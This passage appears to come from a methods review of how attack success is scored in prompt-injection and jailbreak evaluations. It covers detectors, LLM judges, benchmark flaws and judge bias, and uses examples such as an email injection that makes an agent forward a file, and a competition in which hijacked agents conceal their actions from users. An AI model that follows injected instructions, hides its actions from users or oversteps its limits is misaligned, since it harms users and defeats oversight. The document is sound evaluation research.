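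Garak's two probe families for prompt injection have different primary detectors. The promptinject family tries to make the model repeat a certain string, and according to the *Prompt injection* guide, its detector is specific to that family and looks for exactly that string. The latentinjection family hides instructions in documents such as résumés and financial reports, and garak assigns it a general detector for lists of trigger phrases. Both detectors look for planted text, so they might agree closely if they scored the same outputs. In a default run they score different outputs, so a gap between the two families' results could come partly from the detectors. Comparisons within promptinject don't have this problem, because its probes share a detector.

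Keeping the scorer fixed also makes comparisons between models safer. According to garak's *Calibration* page, the software compares a model's pass rate with the average of a reference group of models on the same probe and detector. A user can therefore learn that a model is unusually weak against one kind of injection. The pass rates for two different probes are not a fair measure of which attack is stronger.

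Users can override garak's default pairing of probes and detectors. Its *Managing it* page describes a second mode that runs every chosen probe with every chosen detector, and NVIDIA documents a setting that replaces each probe's default detectors with one named detector. The code example for that setting applies the dan.DAN detector to the latentinjection probes. That detector searches for markers such as "[DAN]", which show that a model has adopted the persona of a well-known jailbreak. A model that follows an instruction hidden in a résumé would not normally print one. The TPR and FPR would both be close to zero, and so would the measured ASR of every attack in the family, however often the attacks worked. All the attacks would be scored by the same rule, but the scores would not show which ones worked.

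### Different goals need different checks

One reasonable objection to a shared scoring rule is that attackers have different goals, and a single check would be wrong for most of them. A harness has to check the sent folder to find out whether an assistant forwarded a file, and the bank account to find out whether it transferred money. If the attacker wanted a misleading summary, a person or a program has to read the summary.

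Testers can compare competing hypotheses fairly by keeping the check for each goal fixed and giving every condition the same mix of goals. AgentDojo is built this way, with one security function per attacker goal. A newer part of garak, *Context-Aware Scanning (CAS)*, similarly separates an attack's technique from its intent, the behaviour the attacker wants, and assigns detectors to the intent. One technique can then run against many intents, and the report breaks down the results by technique and intent. The garak developers still described the feature as experimental and incomplete in July 2026.

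Suppose goal $g$ makes up a share $w_g$ of the cases in both conditions and has its own check, with error rates $\text{TPR}_g$ and $\text{FPR}_g$. The expected difference in ASR is then

$$\sum_g w_g\,(\text{TPR}_g-\text{FPR}_g)\,(a_{1g}-a_{0g})$$

where $a_{1g}$ and $a_{0g}$ are the true success rates on that goal. If one attack is better on every goal, its overall ASR should also be higher. If each attack is better on some goals, the overall order can still go wrong, because goals with accurate checks count for more than goals with poor ones.

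Suppose half the cases ask for a forwarded file, which code checks without error, and half ask for a misleading summary, which a judge checks with a true positive rate of 0.60 and a false positive rate of 0.20. Attack A's true success rate is 20% on the file cases and 50% on the summary cases, while attack B's is 30% on both. The true averages are therefore 35% for A and 30% for B. With the judge's errors, the measured summary rates are 40% for A and 32% for B, which makes the measured averages 30% for A and 31% for B. The ranking reverses even though both attacks were scored with the same checks. Reporting each goal separately would correctly show A ahead on summaries and B ahead on files.

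*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* applies this design to jailbreaks on a larger scale. It covers 11 kinds of hazard, with 24 harmful requests for each. Eight open-weight models receive each request both in plain form and as rewritten by jailbreak attacks. An ensemble of LLM judges gives each response two ratings from 0 to 2, one for whether it treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable and one for whether it gives information that makes the behaviour easier. For nine hazards, a 2 on either rating makes the response a violation. For privacy and sexual content, only the second rating counts. The rule for a violation therefore depends on the hazard, but the developers used the same evaluator configuration for all models and for both plain and attacked requests.

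Averaged over all the models, the unsafe-response rate was 11.08% for plain requests and 18.65% under attack. The developers call the difference of 7.57 points the Resilience Gap. They also grade each model by dividing its unsafe-response rate by that of a reference model. The reference model and the grade boundaries are the same in both conditions, so that a model's grade doesn't change because the scoring did.

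Giving both conditions the same mix of hazards mattered a great deal here because the unsafe rate for plain requests was 1.56% for violent crimes but 20.31% for sexual content. Under attack, the rates were 16.67% for violent crimes and 17.67% for sexual content. If the plain set had contained only sexual content and the attacked set only violent crimes, the attacks would have seemed to lower the unsafe rate by 3.64 points, even though they raised the rate for violent crimes by 15.11 points.

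The benchmark's developers warn against taking the drop in the gap from 19.8 points in version 0.5 to 7.57 as a sign that models have become much harder to jailbreak, because the two versions used different models, requests, attacks and evaluators. In the new results, the three smaller models had an average gap of about 21 points, which suggests that the choice of models accounts for much of the drop. Three models are too few to be sure, though, and the published gaps aren't enough to work out how much the change of evaluator contributed.

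### Calibrating scorers that differ

Another objection is that scorers don't have to match if researchers know each one's true-positive and false-positive rates. They can use those rates to estimate the true attack success rate from each measured rate, then compare the estimates.

Calibrating two different scorers does work, but it requires each scorer's error rates on the condition it scored. To get them, people have to label a sample of runs from each condition by the same criterion, and those labels are then the common scoring rule. Calibration can correct for differences in how accurately the scorers apply a criterion, but it can't determine whether an email left in the drafts folder should count as a successful attack.

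Published error rates are often a poor substitute for such labels because they were measured on other responses. In its validation data, the evaluator in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* missed 16.4% of violations and flagged 37.9% of safe responses. At those error rates, it would be expected to flag at least 37.9% of the benchmark's responses, even if all of them were safe. The measured unsafe rates were only 11.08% and 18.65%, so the evaluator must have wrongly flagged a much smaller share of safe responses on the benchmark than in the validation data.

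That set had 859 labelled responses to only 15 original requests, from a partly different group of models and attacks. It may have contained more ambiguous or encoded answers, which judges find difficult, and fewer plain refusals. Correcting the benchmark's results with the published error rates would give a negative number of unsafe responses. The developers argue that the evaluator is stable enough for relative grades, because an error common to all the models also affects the reference model. But they accept that errors may vary between attacks, hazards and models, and so may not cancel.

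A single quality score is even less useful for calibration. garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* ranks detectors by F1, which combines precision with the share of real successes found, and rates any score above 0.8 as excellent. The sample entry in the documentation has an F1 of 0.85 and a TPR of 0.90, but the detector clears only 75% of harmless responses, so its FPR is 0.25. If the true success rate were 10%, such a detector would give an expected ASR of 31.5%. garak's developers have not evaluated every detector, and some of their reference labels come from LLMs.

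Calibration also no longer applies when the scorer changes. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues followed StrongREJECT's published instructions but ran them on a different model from the original. They point out that the original accuracy checks don't show how accurate their version is. The same would be true if a provider updated the model behind a judge halfway through a study. Rescoring stored transcripts from both halves with the new version would avoid the problem.

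## What counts as a successful injection

Researchers who use one scoring rule for every condition still have to decide what counts as success. An injection can get an assistant to repeat the attacker's instruction, attempt the requested action, complete it, or complete it without the user noticing. To detect these outcomes, a test harness can search the output for a marker string, look for a matching tool call, compare the state of the environment before and after the run, or have a judge read the transcript.

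### Four checks on one run

In one run of the email example, the assistant opens the organiser's message and finds the instruction to forward travel-plan.pdf to an outside address. Its mail tool uses separate calls to prepare a draft and to send it. The assistant prepares a draft with the file attached but gets one letter of the address wrong. It never sends the draft, so the file stays in the mailbox. It then writes its summary, which quotes the instruction in full, including the correct address.

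A marker check tests whether the target's output contains a string chosen by the tester. It suits attacks whose only goal is a particular output, as in the contest described in *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023), where each of ten challenges had its own target output. False positives occur when the model quotes, translates or warns about the instruction. False negatives occur when it obeys in different words, or acts through a tool and never prints the marker. Markers can be harmless, so no one has to decide whether an answer is dangerous. Zhang and colleagues gave models pairs of conflicting instructions, such as to reply "HELLO" or "GOODBYE". Other pairs asked for a sentence about a cat or a dog, which has no fixed string to match, and a judge decided which instruction the model had followed.

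A tool-call check tests the name of each tool in the call log and, in stricter versions, the call's arguments. Zhang and colleagues used the loosest version, which counts any call to the target function as a success, in DirectInject, their benchmark of injected documents. This works because the user wants only a summary and some answers, which require no tools. In an email test, the same check would produce a false positive whenever a user asked the assistant to forward something. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) avoids this by also testing an argument. In its sample case, a call to the email tool counts only if the recipient's address matches a pattern for the attacker's.

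Strict matching of arguments misses some successful injections. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) gives an attempt 0.4 points for calling the right tool and up to 0.6 for the arguments, and counts it as a success only if the total is above 0.99. Numbers have to match exactly and text almost exactly, so an email that leaks a secret in different words fails. However, the text comparison ignores the order of characters, so an account number stored as text would pass with two digits swapped. The harness scores only the model's next turn, so it would miss an agent that opened another file before obeying the injection.

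A state check compares the environment before and after the run. Checking for one particular message in the sent folder produces few false positives or false negatives. Checking for any change is less reliable, because harmless tool calls change the environment too. For this reason, *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026), a study of injections that wait for a trigger, uses such changes only as a secondary signal. Its main criterion is whether the malicious call ran. State checks also miss attacks that leave no trace in the recorded state, such as getting the assistant to reveal a password in its answer.

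A judge reads the transcript and decides whether the agent did what the attacker wanted, which helps when the goal has no fixed form. The verdict depends on how the judge's instructions define success. *Divide and Inject* (2026), which tests injections split into fragments, requires the agent to have performed the action on the correct target. The content need not match exactly, but merely reading the malicious text is not enough. Similarly, the INFUSE rubric does not count merely quoting an injection as a compromise. The judge in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* decides whether the attacker's goal "was/is being achieved", which could include an unfinished action.

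Judges may mistake discussing an instruction for obeying it, or miss one call in a long log. These errors may be more common in one condition than another. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) reduces what its judge has to read by first using code to extract one field, such as the text of the emails sent to one recipient. The judge answers a yes-or-no question about that field alone, and the majority of three answers is the verdict.

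Applied to the run with the misspelt address, each kind of check can give either verdict:

| Check | Looser version | Verdict | Stricter version | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker string | Answer contains the outside address | Success | Answer consists only of the address | Failure |
| Tool call | Agent called the mail tool | Success | Agent called it with the right file and address | Failure |
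| State | Anything in the mailbox changed | Success | Sent folder holds the file, addressed correctly | Failure |
| Judge | Goal was achieved or in progress | Possibly success | Agent completed the action on the correct target | Failure |

Whether this run counts as a success depends less on the kind of check than on how much of the attacker's goal the check requires. *AgentArmor* (2025), a defence that analyses an agent's actions as if they were a program, has a judge prompt with labels for partial success. One is for an agent that performs only part of the requested action, and another is for an agent that performs it with a wrong parameter. The assistant did both, so these labels don't settle how to classify the run. The tester must also decide which labels count towards the attack success rate (ASR).

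### Attempted and completed actions

Zhang and colleagues applied a strict and a relaxed criterion to AgentDojo, and this kind of run counts as a successful injection only under the relaxed one. For six of the ten models, the choice of criterion made no difference when untrusted content arrived as text. The relaxed criterion raised the success rate by at most 5.4 points for text and 6.2 points for images.

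Small increases can still change how good a defence looks. With GPT-5.4 mini, the strict criterion counted successful attacks in 38 of the 130 pairs of user task and attacker goal when the content was text, and in 10 when it was an image. The relaxed criterion raised these counts to 42 and 16. Turning text into images therefore removed 74% of the successful attacks by the strict criterion but 62% by the relaxed one.

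One possible reason is that the model obeyed the injection but misread the attacker's account number in the image. Zhang and colleagues tested this separately by having models copy out pages from AgentDojo, looking especially at words containing a digit or part of an email or web address. GPT-5.4 mini copied all of these words correctly from text but only 97.3% from images, and many of the errors across models involved long runs of digits. Misreading may explain some of the gap for GPT-5.4 mini, but it doesn't explain the two largest gaps, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite copied 100% and 99.6% of these words correctly from images.

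The better criterion depends on the hypothesis. A bank that wants to know how often money would reach an attacker should use the strict criterion. A researcher who claims that models are less likely to obey instructions in images should use the relaxed one, because a model that attempts a transfer but mistypes the account has still obeyed. Reporting both, as Zhang and colleagues did, shows how much of a defence's effect comes from models trying to follow the injected instructions but making mistakes.

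### Failures that are not resistance

A failed attack is easily mistaken for one the model resisted. Claude Haiku 4.5 had an attack success rate (ASR) of zero under AgentDojo's default system prompt, so no attack succeeded in those runs. This doesn't show that the model recognised the attacks, because it often put off financial actions that lacked detail, and a cautious assistant might put off a payment the user requested for the same reason.

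The fixed templates succeeded on only 2 of 130 pairs even with the new prompt that told the model to act, so few of these attacks had failed earlier just because the model didn't act. The stronger attacks that compromised 97.6% of the banking pairs also ran under the new prompt, so there is no evidence of how much the model's hesitation would have protected against them.

A model can also appear to resist an injection because it lacks the ability to carry it out. If a model can't copy a long account number, a strict check will mark the attack as failed even when the model tries to obey. An agent test can check for this by giving the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary user request, much as Liu and colleagues did with language tasks. If the agent fails then too, its failure under attack is not evidence of resistance.

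In some runs, the target never has a chance to obey the injection. In a test with long tool outputs, Zhang and colleagues first put each output into a single image, and Anthropic's interface rejected many of the images for being too tall. Claude Haiku 4.5 had an ASR of 0%, but it completed only 14% of user tasks, compared with 90% when the content was text. Dividing the content into several images raised task completion to 99% and left the ASR at 0%. The second result is much better evidence for the defence, but the ASR was also 0% for text, so the test couldn't have shown any security benefit from using images.

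In another of their experiments, which used speech instead of images, the interface to a Qwen model rejected all 56 samples of one text template before the model saw them. The reported ASR for text was 50.5%, or 198 of 392 samples. If none of the rejected samples counted as successes, the ASR among samples that reached the model was 58.9%, or 198 of 336.

Harnesses treat broken runs in different ways:

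- In *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, the run aborts if the harness can't find the place where the attack text should go. Otherwise, a target that never received an injection would appear to have resisted it.
- In *Beyond Instruction Override*, a check that raises an error counts as false. A bug in an attack check would therefore lower the ASR.
- In *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, the researchers exclude sets of trials in which the model too often makes no tool call at the first turn, on the assumption that the software failed to parse its calls. This removes parsing failures, but it could also remove a model that deliberately makes no calls.

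Suppose the email example is run 100 times with the attack present. The assistant forwards the file in 10 runs, prepares a draft to the wrong address in 5, and asks the user whether to forward it in 15. Another 10 runs crash before the assistant opens the message. In the remaining 60, it writes the summary and ignores the instruction. The ASR is 10% under the strict criterion and 15% under the relaxed one, or 11.1% and 16.7% without the crashed runs. Only 60 runs clearly show the assistant doing the user's task and ignoring the attacker's, so an ASR of 10% does not mean that it resisted 90% of attacks.

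The 15 questions to the user could count as either successful or failed injections. The user can refuse if the assistant explains that the request came from the email, but may well agree if it presents forwarding as part of the summary task. Checking the sent folder gives the same result for both kinds of question, so someone has to read the transcripts to tell them apart.

### What an audit of two benchmarks found

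Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) found in *Indirect Prompt Injections* that a benchmark's design can also cause errors in ASR and utility. They were testing two defences placed between an agent and its tools. The Minimizer removes unnecessary information from what the agent sends to a tool, and the Sanitizer uses a language model to rewrite each tool's output without the injected instructions. Some of the results seemed to come from the benchmarks, so they examined how the benchmarks worked.

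Agent Security Bench (ASB) has the agent divide each user task into at least two steps and choose tools for each. Some of the tools belong to the attacker, and the attack succeeds if the agent calls one. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that some of these attacker tools perform harmless operations or return harmless-looking output. The Sanitizer does not change this output, but ASB still counts the call as a successful attack.

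A harmless action can count as a successful injection, because an agent that follows an attacker's instruction has been hijacked even if it does no damage. But a tool call alone doesn't show why the agent made it, and the agent may have chosen a harmless tool because it looked useful for the user's task. A control run with the same tools but no attack text would show how often this happens.

A more serious flaw in ASB is that, after the agent chose its tools, the benchmark added the attacker's tool to every step, whether or not the agent had selected it. In one example, a user asked for an assessment of an investment, and the agent chose a market-data tool for one step and a portfolio tool for the other. The benchmark then added a tool called LoanFraud to both steps. The "attack" could therefore succeed without the injection influencing the agent.

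To fix this, Bhagwatkar and colleagues let the agent choose from the full set of tools, which still included the attacker's. GPT-4o's ASR without a defence fell to 9.25%. They give the starting rate as 73.58% in their summary but 67.50% in their detailed results. They concluded that most of the original attack success came from the benchmark and not from the agent's vulnerability.

That conclusion holds for GPT-4o but not for every model. Under the same attack, the fix lowered Llama 3.3 70B's ASR only from 62.58% to 52.92%. Bhagwatkar and colleagues say this model tends to call every available tool at every step. Such a model would call the attacker's tool even without an injection, and the revised benchmark still counts any call to that tool as a success. The 52.92% could therefore include many calls that the attack text didn't cause.

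The fix also helps explain the Sanitizer's results. Bhagwatkar and colleagues attributed its 16.33% ASR with GPT-4o on the original benchmark to the harmless attack tools. The ASR fell to 2.58% once the benchmark stopped adding tools, even though any call still counted as a success. The forced additions seem to have caused most of the apparent failures.

ASB's utility score has problems too. Its tools return fixed responses whatever the input, and an agent gets full credit for calling the expected tools, even in the wrong order, so an agent that calls every tool scores very well. According to Bhagwatkar and colleagues, ASB sets utility to zero if the agent calls an attack tool. But they also report a utility of 96.42% for Llama at an ASR of 62.58%, and the two figures can't both be right under that rule if they cover the same runs.

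The problems found in AgentDojo affect utility. Some injections replace information that the agent needs for the user's task. In one case, a user asks the agent to pay a bill, but the attack text has overwritten the amount and the account number. No agent could complete that task, even one that ignores the attack. The fix keeps the bill and adds the attack text below it. In the revised example, the agent still makes the attacker's transfer but then pays the bill.

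Some utility checks are also too strict because they require an exact change in the environment. One task involves sending a summary to a colleague, and its check requires exactly one new message in her inbox. If the agent sends the summary and also sends her the attacker's link, the check marks the user task as failed. The revised check looks at the content of the messages instead of counting them.

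| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | Original | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| ASR, no defence | 34.22% | 34.32% |
| Utility under attack, no defence | 60.87% | 72.19% |
| Utility under attack, Sanitizer | 67.99% | 72.59% |

The fixes were meant to correct the utility score and, as expected, left the ASR almost unchanged. On the original benchmark, the Sanitizer, Bhagwatkar and colleagues' defence, appeared to raise utility under attack by 7.1 points. The gain on the revised benchmark is 0.4 points, well within the measurement uncertainty. The Sanitizer still lowers the ASR to almost zero against these attacks.

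Utility increased partly because its definition changed. Debenedetti and colleagues' definition rules out adversarial side effects, so a run in which the agent also sends the attacker's link should fail, but it can pass under the revised definition. Both definitions are reasonable, but utility figures from the two versions are not comparable.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues also criticise InjecAgent, another benchmark for indirect injections, because it doesn't measure utility. Some of its attacks are ambiguous. In one, a user asks about the latest email on a project, and the email asks the agent to give an emergency vehicle priority at certain intersections. Without more context, it is hard to tell whether that is an attack or part of the agent's task. Bhagwatkar and colleagues recommend that future studies use their revised version of AgentDojo instead of ASB and InjecAgent figures. They advise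 that new benchmarks leave tool choices to the agent, preserve the information that user tasks need, test whether the agent met the user's actual goal, and include stronger attacks.

### When the attack must also stay hidden

Some tests require an attack to do more than complete the attacker's action. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition run by the AI security company Gray Swan, in which attackers also had to conceal the hijack from the user. Over three weeks, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to check for urgent emails, and the attacker has to make the agent mark an email about a critical deadline as read and leave that email out of its summary.

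The competition used two checks. A program looked for the harmful action in the agent's tool calls or computer actions. A judge then rated the agent's final answer from 0 to 10 on one to three criteria, always including concealment, and every rating had to be above 7. According to the paper, 32 of the 41 scenarios used both checks, 7 used only the program and 2 used only the judge, so the overall ASR combines three definitions of success. The announcement, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026), gives a simpler rule, that an attack counts only if the agent performs the action and hides it.

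Where both checks apply, the ASR is a product:

$$\text{ASR}=P(\text{harmful action})\times P(\text{concealed}\mid\text{harmful action})$$

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest ASR, 8.5%. About 16% of attempts against it passed the check for the harmful action, and the paper gives about 53% as the pass rate for both checks. Since 53% of 16% is about 8.5%, the 53% appears to be the share of harmful actions that also passed the judge. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest ASR, 0.5%, and a corresponding share of 23.7%, which implies a harmful-action rate of about 2.1%. Gemini's ASR was therefore about 17 times Claude's, but its harmful-action rate was only about 8 times as high.

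The two parts of the ASR, harmful action and concealment, don't always rise and fall together. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had a lower overall ASR than Nova 1 Premier, but a larger share of its harmful actions passed the judge (37.8% compared with 33.2%). A defence could also affect only one part. Suppose an agent performs the attacker's action in 10% of attempts and conceals it in half of those, for an ASR of 5%. If a new prompt tells the agent to report everything it does, the concealed share might fall to a tenth and the ASR to 1%. Users would be better able to respond, but the lower ASR wouldn't mean fewer hijacks, because the agent would still perform the attacker's action in 10% of attempts.

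The 16% also doesn't measure how often attackers would have succeeded if they hadn't needed to hide anything. Participants wrote their attacks to satisfy both requirements, and instructions that help to conceal an action might make the agent more or less likely to perform it. Participants also saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attempt for judging, and attempts they didn't submit still counted in the total. They would have had little reason to submit an attempt if the agent had told the user about the action, so the data may miss some hijacks that were obvious to the user. Gray Swan has since repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model.

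A test can also require the attacker to leave the user's task intact. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a study of adaptive attacks, includes a human competition on AgentDojo in which an attack scored only if the agent completed both the user's task and the attacker's. For the main results, the researchers counted only the attacker's task, as they had for automated attacks. In the earlier example of 100 email runs, suppose the assistant forwarded the file in 35 runs and also wrote the summary in 25 of those. The ASR would be 35% if only the attacker's task counted and 25% if both tasks had to be completed.

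## When a shared scorer still favours one side

A shared scorer keeps a comparison fair only if its mistakes are equally common in every condition. They often aren't, because different models, defences and attacks lead to different kinds of output, some of which are harder to score.

### Equal accuracy is not enough

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that each have a true attack success rate (ASR) of 0.5. The judge labels 80% of each system's responses correctly, yet its labels give an expected ASR of 0.46 for system A and 0.60 for system B.

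The error rates behind these figures follow from the formula for the expected ASR. At a true rate of 0.5, the expected ASR is the average of the true positive rate (TPR) and the false positive rate (FPR), and an accuracy of 80% means that the two rates differ by 0.6. Only one pair of rates then fits each system:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
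| Expected ASR | 0.46 | 0.60 |

The judge misses more successful attacks on system A and marks more failed attacks as successes on system B. Accuracy counts both mistakes the same way, although a missed success lowers the measured ASR and a false positive raises it. A validation report that gave 80% accuracy for both systems would look reassuring but would not show this bias.

With these error rates, if both systems have the same true rate, B's expected ASR under this judge is 14 points higher than A's, whatever that rate is. A's true rate would have to be about 23 points above B's for their expected ASRs to be equal.

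For any two conditions with true rates $a_1$ and $a_0$, the expected difference in ASR is

$$(\text{TPR}_0-\text{FPR}_0)(a_1-a_0)+\big[a_1(\text{TPR}_1-\text{TPR}_0)+(1-a_1)(\text{FPR}_1-\text{FPR}_0)\big]$$

The first term is the real difference, reduced by the scorer's errors. The part in square brackets comes entirely from the change in error rates. It is a weighted average of the change in TPR and the change in FPR, so it can't exceed the larger of the two. If neither rate changes by more than 10 points between conditions, the scorer alone can't produce an expected gap of 30 points, but it can produce one of 5. When few attacks succeed, nearly all the weight is on the change in FPR.

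Judges do make unequal errors of this kind. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak study by Andriushchenko and colleagues, whose judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive style of safe response for harmful but rarely made this mistake on other models. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's performance separately for each target and for each attack method, but jailbreak studies seldom report it by target.

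### Eight evaluators on the same responses

Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, measured the effect of changing only the scorer. They first reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, the practice of attacking a model to find its failures. Only 5 developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left the decision to an evaluator model.

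They then collected 2,080 responses to harmful requests. Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B each received 520 requests under each of two attacks. One was GCG, which searches for a string of characters to add to the prompt. The other was refusal-direction ablation, which suppresses a pattern of internal model activity associated with refusing. Eight evaluators scored every response: a list of refusal phrases, three classifiers and four GPT-4o judge prompts. The first author also labelled the 1,040 GCG responses without seeing the evaluators' verdicts.

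GCG succeeded on 4.2% of requests to Llama 2 and 5.0% of requests to Llama 3 according to the human labels, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.66). The eight evaluators' ASRs for the same responses ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. They all agreed on 928 of the 1,040 responses, nearly all of them failures. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 responses that humans had labelled successes. Overall accuracy would barely reflect these disagreements, because a scorer that labelled every response a failure would be right 95% of the time.

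Six of the evaluators put the two models within a point of each other. The HarmBench classifier found Llama 2 more vulnerable, by 4.4% to 1.9%, while OpenAI's Moderation service found Llama 3 more vulnerable, by 7.7% to 3.5%. The first gap had a p-value of 0.03 but was not significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. The second had a p-value of 0.03 even after the correction. The published rates and error totals imply these counts:

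| | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Successes by the human labels | 22 | 26 |
| HarmBench classifier: real successes found | 17 | 10 |
| HarmBench classifier: false positives | 6 | 0 |
| OpenAI Moderation: real successes found | 7 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation: false positives | 11 | 34 |

The HarmBench classifier identified 77% of the human-labelled successes on Llama 2 and 38% on Llama 3. Of the 16 successes it missed on Llama 3, 14 were responses to requests for misinformation, such as fake news or fake reviews.

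OpenAI Moderation found few of the real successes on either model, and the gap between its scores for the two comes from false positives. On Llama 3, it flagged 34 responses that the human annotator had counted as failures, and the list of refusal phrases identified 32 of these as refusals. Most were refusals to explain how to make bombs or other weapons. The service scores the response alone, so it can mistake a refusal that mentions a bomb for dangerous content. The only statistically significant difference between the models under GCG therefore came from refusals, which an ASR should not count.

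Some disagreements come from different criteria rather than mistakes. OpenAI Moderation has no category for misinformation, which accounts for 23 of the 35 successes it missed. In another case, Llama 3 answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates. OpenAI Moderation and Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, flagged it for violence, but the HarmBench classifier and one of the judges treated it as parody. Researchers can settle such cases by stating a criterion, but that wouldn't stop a scorer from flagging refusals.

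The human labels are a useful but uncertain reference. One person assigned them, using a criterion written after a pilot round. With only 48 successes, a few different decisions would matter. The data come from jailbreaks of two old models, with English requests from a single dataset. Wan and colleagues also ran GCG with less computation than its developers had used, so the low ASRs don't measure how strong the attack can be.

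Refusal-direction ablation had a far higher ASR than GCG on both models under every evaluator, with gaps between 58.1 and 91.0 points (p < 0.001 for every evaluator after correction). Nobody labelled the ablation responses by hand, so the evaluators' error rates on them are unknown. But unequal errors could explain the smallest gap only if an error rate differed by at least 58 points between the attacks. OpenAI Moderation's FPR on Llama 3 was about 7% under GCG and would have to be around 65% under ablation to account for the gap. The seven other evaluators would need similarly large shifts in the same direction. A few misread refusals can produce a difference of two or three points between models, so a difference that small may disappear or reverse when the scorer changes.

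### Outputs that are harder to score

In a prompt-injection test, an agent's warning about the injection is the nearest equivalent of a refusal that mentions a bomb. In the human check by Nguyen and colleagues, the judge wrongly reported a compromise in 4 of the 34 runs (11.8%) where the agent recognised and refused the injection, and in 9 of the 117 runs (7.7%) where the agent didn't obey the injection but showed no sign of recognising it as an attack. The sample is too small to establish whether a difference of this size is real. If it is, a defence that teaches agents to report injections would increase the judge's false positives.

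Incoherent output is another source of error. Attacks like GCG add strings that aren't natural language, and the target may respond with nonsense. Chouldechova and colleagues cite work by Mei and colleagues in which hallucinated responses led common judges to report false successes, and suggest that attacks with unnatural strings may benefit from such errors more than attacks in plain language. Huang and colleagues had to filter out responses made up only of technical markers because their classifier counted them as harmful.

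*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tests whether judges' errors vary in this way, again on jailbreaks. It compares four judges' verdicts with 6,642 human labels. The labelled responses came from four open-weight models, which were given plain requests and four kinds of attack. Accuracy depended on the combination of attack and model. On plain requests, with sets balanced between harmful and harmless responses, the HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45% of responses from Llama 3.1 8B and up to 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. An error rate measured for an attack on one model may therefore be wrong for the same attack on another.

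The paper's main claim, that judges do little better than chance, applies to a hard subset of responses. People labelled only responses that another automated judge had flagged as harmful, which removed most of the plain refusals that judges get right. The four judges would probably be much more accurate on a complete test. The differences between attacks and models still matter, because the responses in this subset are the ones that could inflate an ASR.

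Differences in response length may also lead a shared scorer to favour one side. HarmBench fixes response length because length affects the attack success rate (ASR), and Chouldechova and colleagues consider it plausible that this happens because judges make different mistakes at different lengths. Cutting an agent's transcript to a fixed length might remove the harmful action.

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their limits, compared three judges with human labels on 200 sampled instances. The judges agreed strongly with people on questions such as whether the agent had damaged its environment. They struggled to decide whether the agent had followed its instructions, which required tracking every action through a long log. These were not injection tests, but a judge has a similar job when it must find one forwarded file among fifty tool calls. If a defence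 makes the agent take more steps, the judge may miss more of the attacks that get through.

Very short answers cause the opposite error. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026), which presents an injection defence, reports that judges often mistook legitimate one-word answers such as "yes" for the effect of an attack. This inflated the ASR, so the researchers scored the benchmark with short answers by matching whole words instead. They kept a judge for two other benchmarks, where it agreed closely with human reviewers on 100 outputs.

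### Judges and their own model family

A judge may also be lenient towards models related to it. To test for this, Nguyen and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on the 2,996 shared runs with those of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4o-mini reported a compromise rate 1.0 point below the other two judges' average on runs by GPT models, and 1.5 points above it on runs by all other models. The gap between these two results, 2.4 points when calculated from unrounded figures, is their estimate of the judge's leniency towards its own family.

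A bias of 2.4 points is small compared with the range of ASRs in the benchmark, from 3.2% to 41.9%, and the three judges ranked the models in much the same order. But it could reverse close comparisons, such as the one between GPT-5.4 (12.6%) and Gemma 3 27B (13.8%). The estimate is also relative to two judges that may themselves be biased. If the Claude and Gemini judges scored Claude and Gemini models leniently, GPT-4o-mini would appear to score those models harshly even if it treated every family alike.

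Hiding the target's name from the judge helps only if the judge can't recognise the target's style. *Beyond Instruction Override* uses Claude Sonnet 4 both as a judge and as one of the agents under test, but the judge reads only one extracted field, so it sees less of each agent's style. Human annotators agreed with 173 of 178 verdicts (97.2%). These verdicts covered both attacks and user tasks, and some were made by code alone. Five disagreements across four models are too few to show whether any model had an advantage.

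### How well judges read injection transcripts

The same judge can do well on one kind of injection test and poorly on another. *PISmith* (2026) trains an attack generator by reinforcement learning and uses GPT-4o-mini to judge whether a model's response carried out the injected task. The judge agreed with two human annotators on 196 of 200 cases, and in the other four it counted a partial or ambiguous response as a success.

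The paper treats 4 false positives in 200 cases as an upper bound of 2% on the judge's false positive rate. But that rate should be calculated over the attacks that really failed, not all 200. If 150 attacks had really succeeded, four false positives among the other 50 would give a rate of 8%. The type of error also matters, because this judge would understate the benefit of a defence that turns full compliance into partial compliance.

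When Nguyen and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to read the logs of command-line agents, it missed 24 of the 60 runs that people had labelled as compromised. Its agreement with the human labels, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The majority verdict of the three judges had a kappa of 0.92 and identified 95% of the compromised runs.

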